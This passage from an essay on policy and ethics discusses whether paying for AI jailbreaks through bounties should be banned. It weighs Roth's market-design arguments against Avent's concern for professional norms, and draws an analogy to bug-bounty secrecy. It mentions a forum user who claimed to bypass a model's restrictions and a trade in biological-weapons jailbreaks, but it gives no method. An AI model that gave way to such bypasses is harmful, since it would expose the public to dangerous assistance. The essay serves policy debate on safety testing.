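If the trade in jailbreaks is dangerous, a government could ban payment for them. Roth is skeptical of bans when willing buyers and sellers remain. In the Stanford University article, he compares hiring a killer with buying drugs. Both carry severe penalties in the United States. Contract killing is so rare that the FBI doesn't count it separately in its crime statistics, but opioid overdoses kill more than 100,000 people a year. Nobody wants to be a murder victim, whereas drug users seek out their sellers. Roth also argues that a ban needs social support, because people who see nothing wrong with a trade won't help suppress it.

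The comparison does not prove that drug bans fail, since more people might use drugs if they were legal. Roth says he is not making a moral judgment about the bans. He wants governments to ask whether a ban reduces the behavior, what else it causes, and whether regulation would work better.

A ban on jailbreak bounties would probably end them, because OpenAI and Anthropic are unlikely to buy jailbreaks in secret. But it wouldn't stop people from looking for jailbreaks. ZeroFox found a forum user who claimed to have bypassed some of Fable 5's restrictions within a day of its release and gave the method away. After a ban, the remaining buyers would be those who want to use the flaws rather than fix them.

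A ban on selling biological jailbreaks to strangers wouldn't stop every willing trader. But hardly anyone would defend the trade, and testers, companies and forum users would all have reasons to report a seller. In these respects, the ban would be more like the law against hiring a killer than the laws against drugs.

Avent would object that Roth's questions cover only the effects that people know to measure. He argues that people follow a shared norm partly because it belongs to their identity, and will make sacrifices for it that they wouldn't make out of self-interest. For example, a biologist might refuse to help a stranger get weapons advice, no matter the pay. If bounties led biologists to see such advice as ordinary merchandise, each bounty could pass the test above while all of them together weakened a restraint that protects everyone.

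Something similar may have happened in computer security. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars who found that nondisclosure agreements in bug bounties had begun to erode the older custom of publishing a flaw once it was fixed. No company deciding whether to open a bounty would have counted that loss. But the loss came from secrecy rather than payment, and the critics could name the custom they were defending. If someone who objects to biological bounties can also name a custom they would erode, that loss should count in the decision. If she can't, her unease is a reason to look for one, but only a weak reason to give up a scheme that gets dangerous flaws fixed.

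Avent and Roth agree that reciting the gains from trade rarely changes anyone's mind. Avent suggests showing people where their distaste conflicts with their deeper commitments. Someone who opposes biological bounties because she fears biological weapons may not care that a bounty has an expected benefit of $1.1 million, but she might care that without it, the next person to find the flaw could have no reason to report it.
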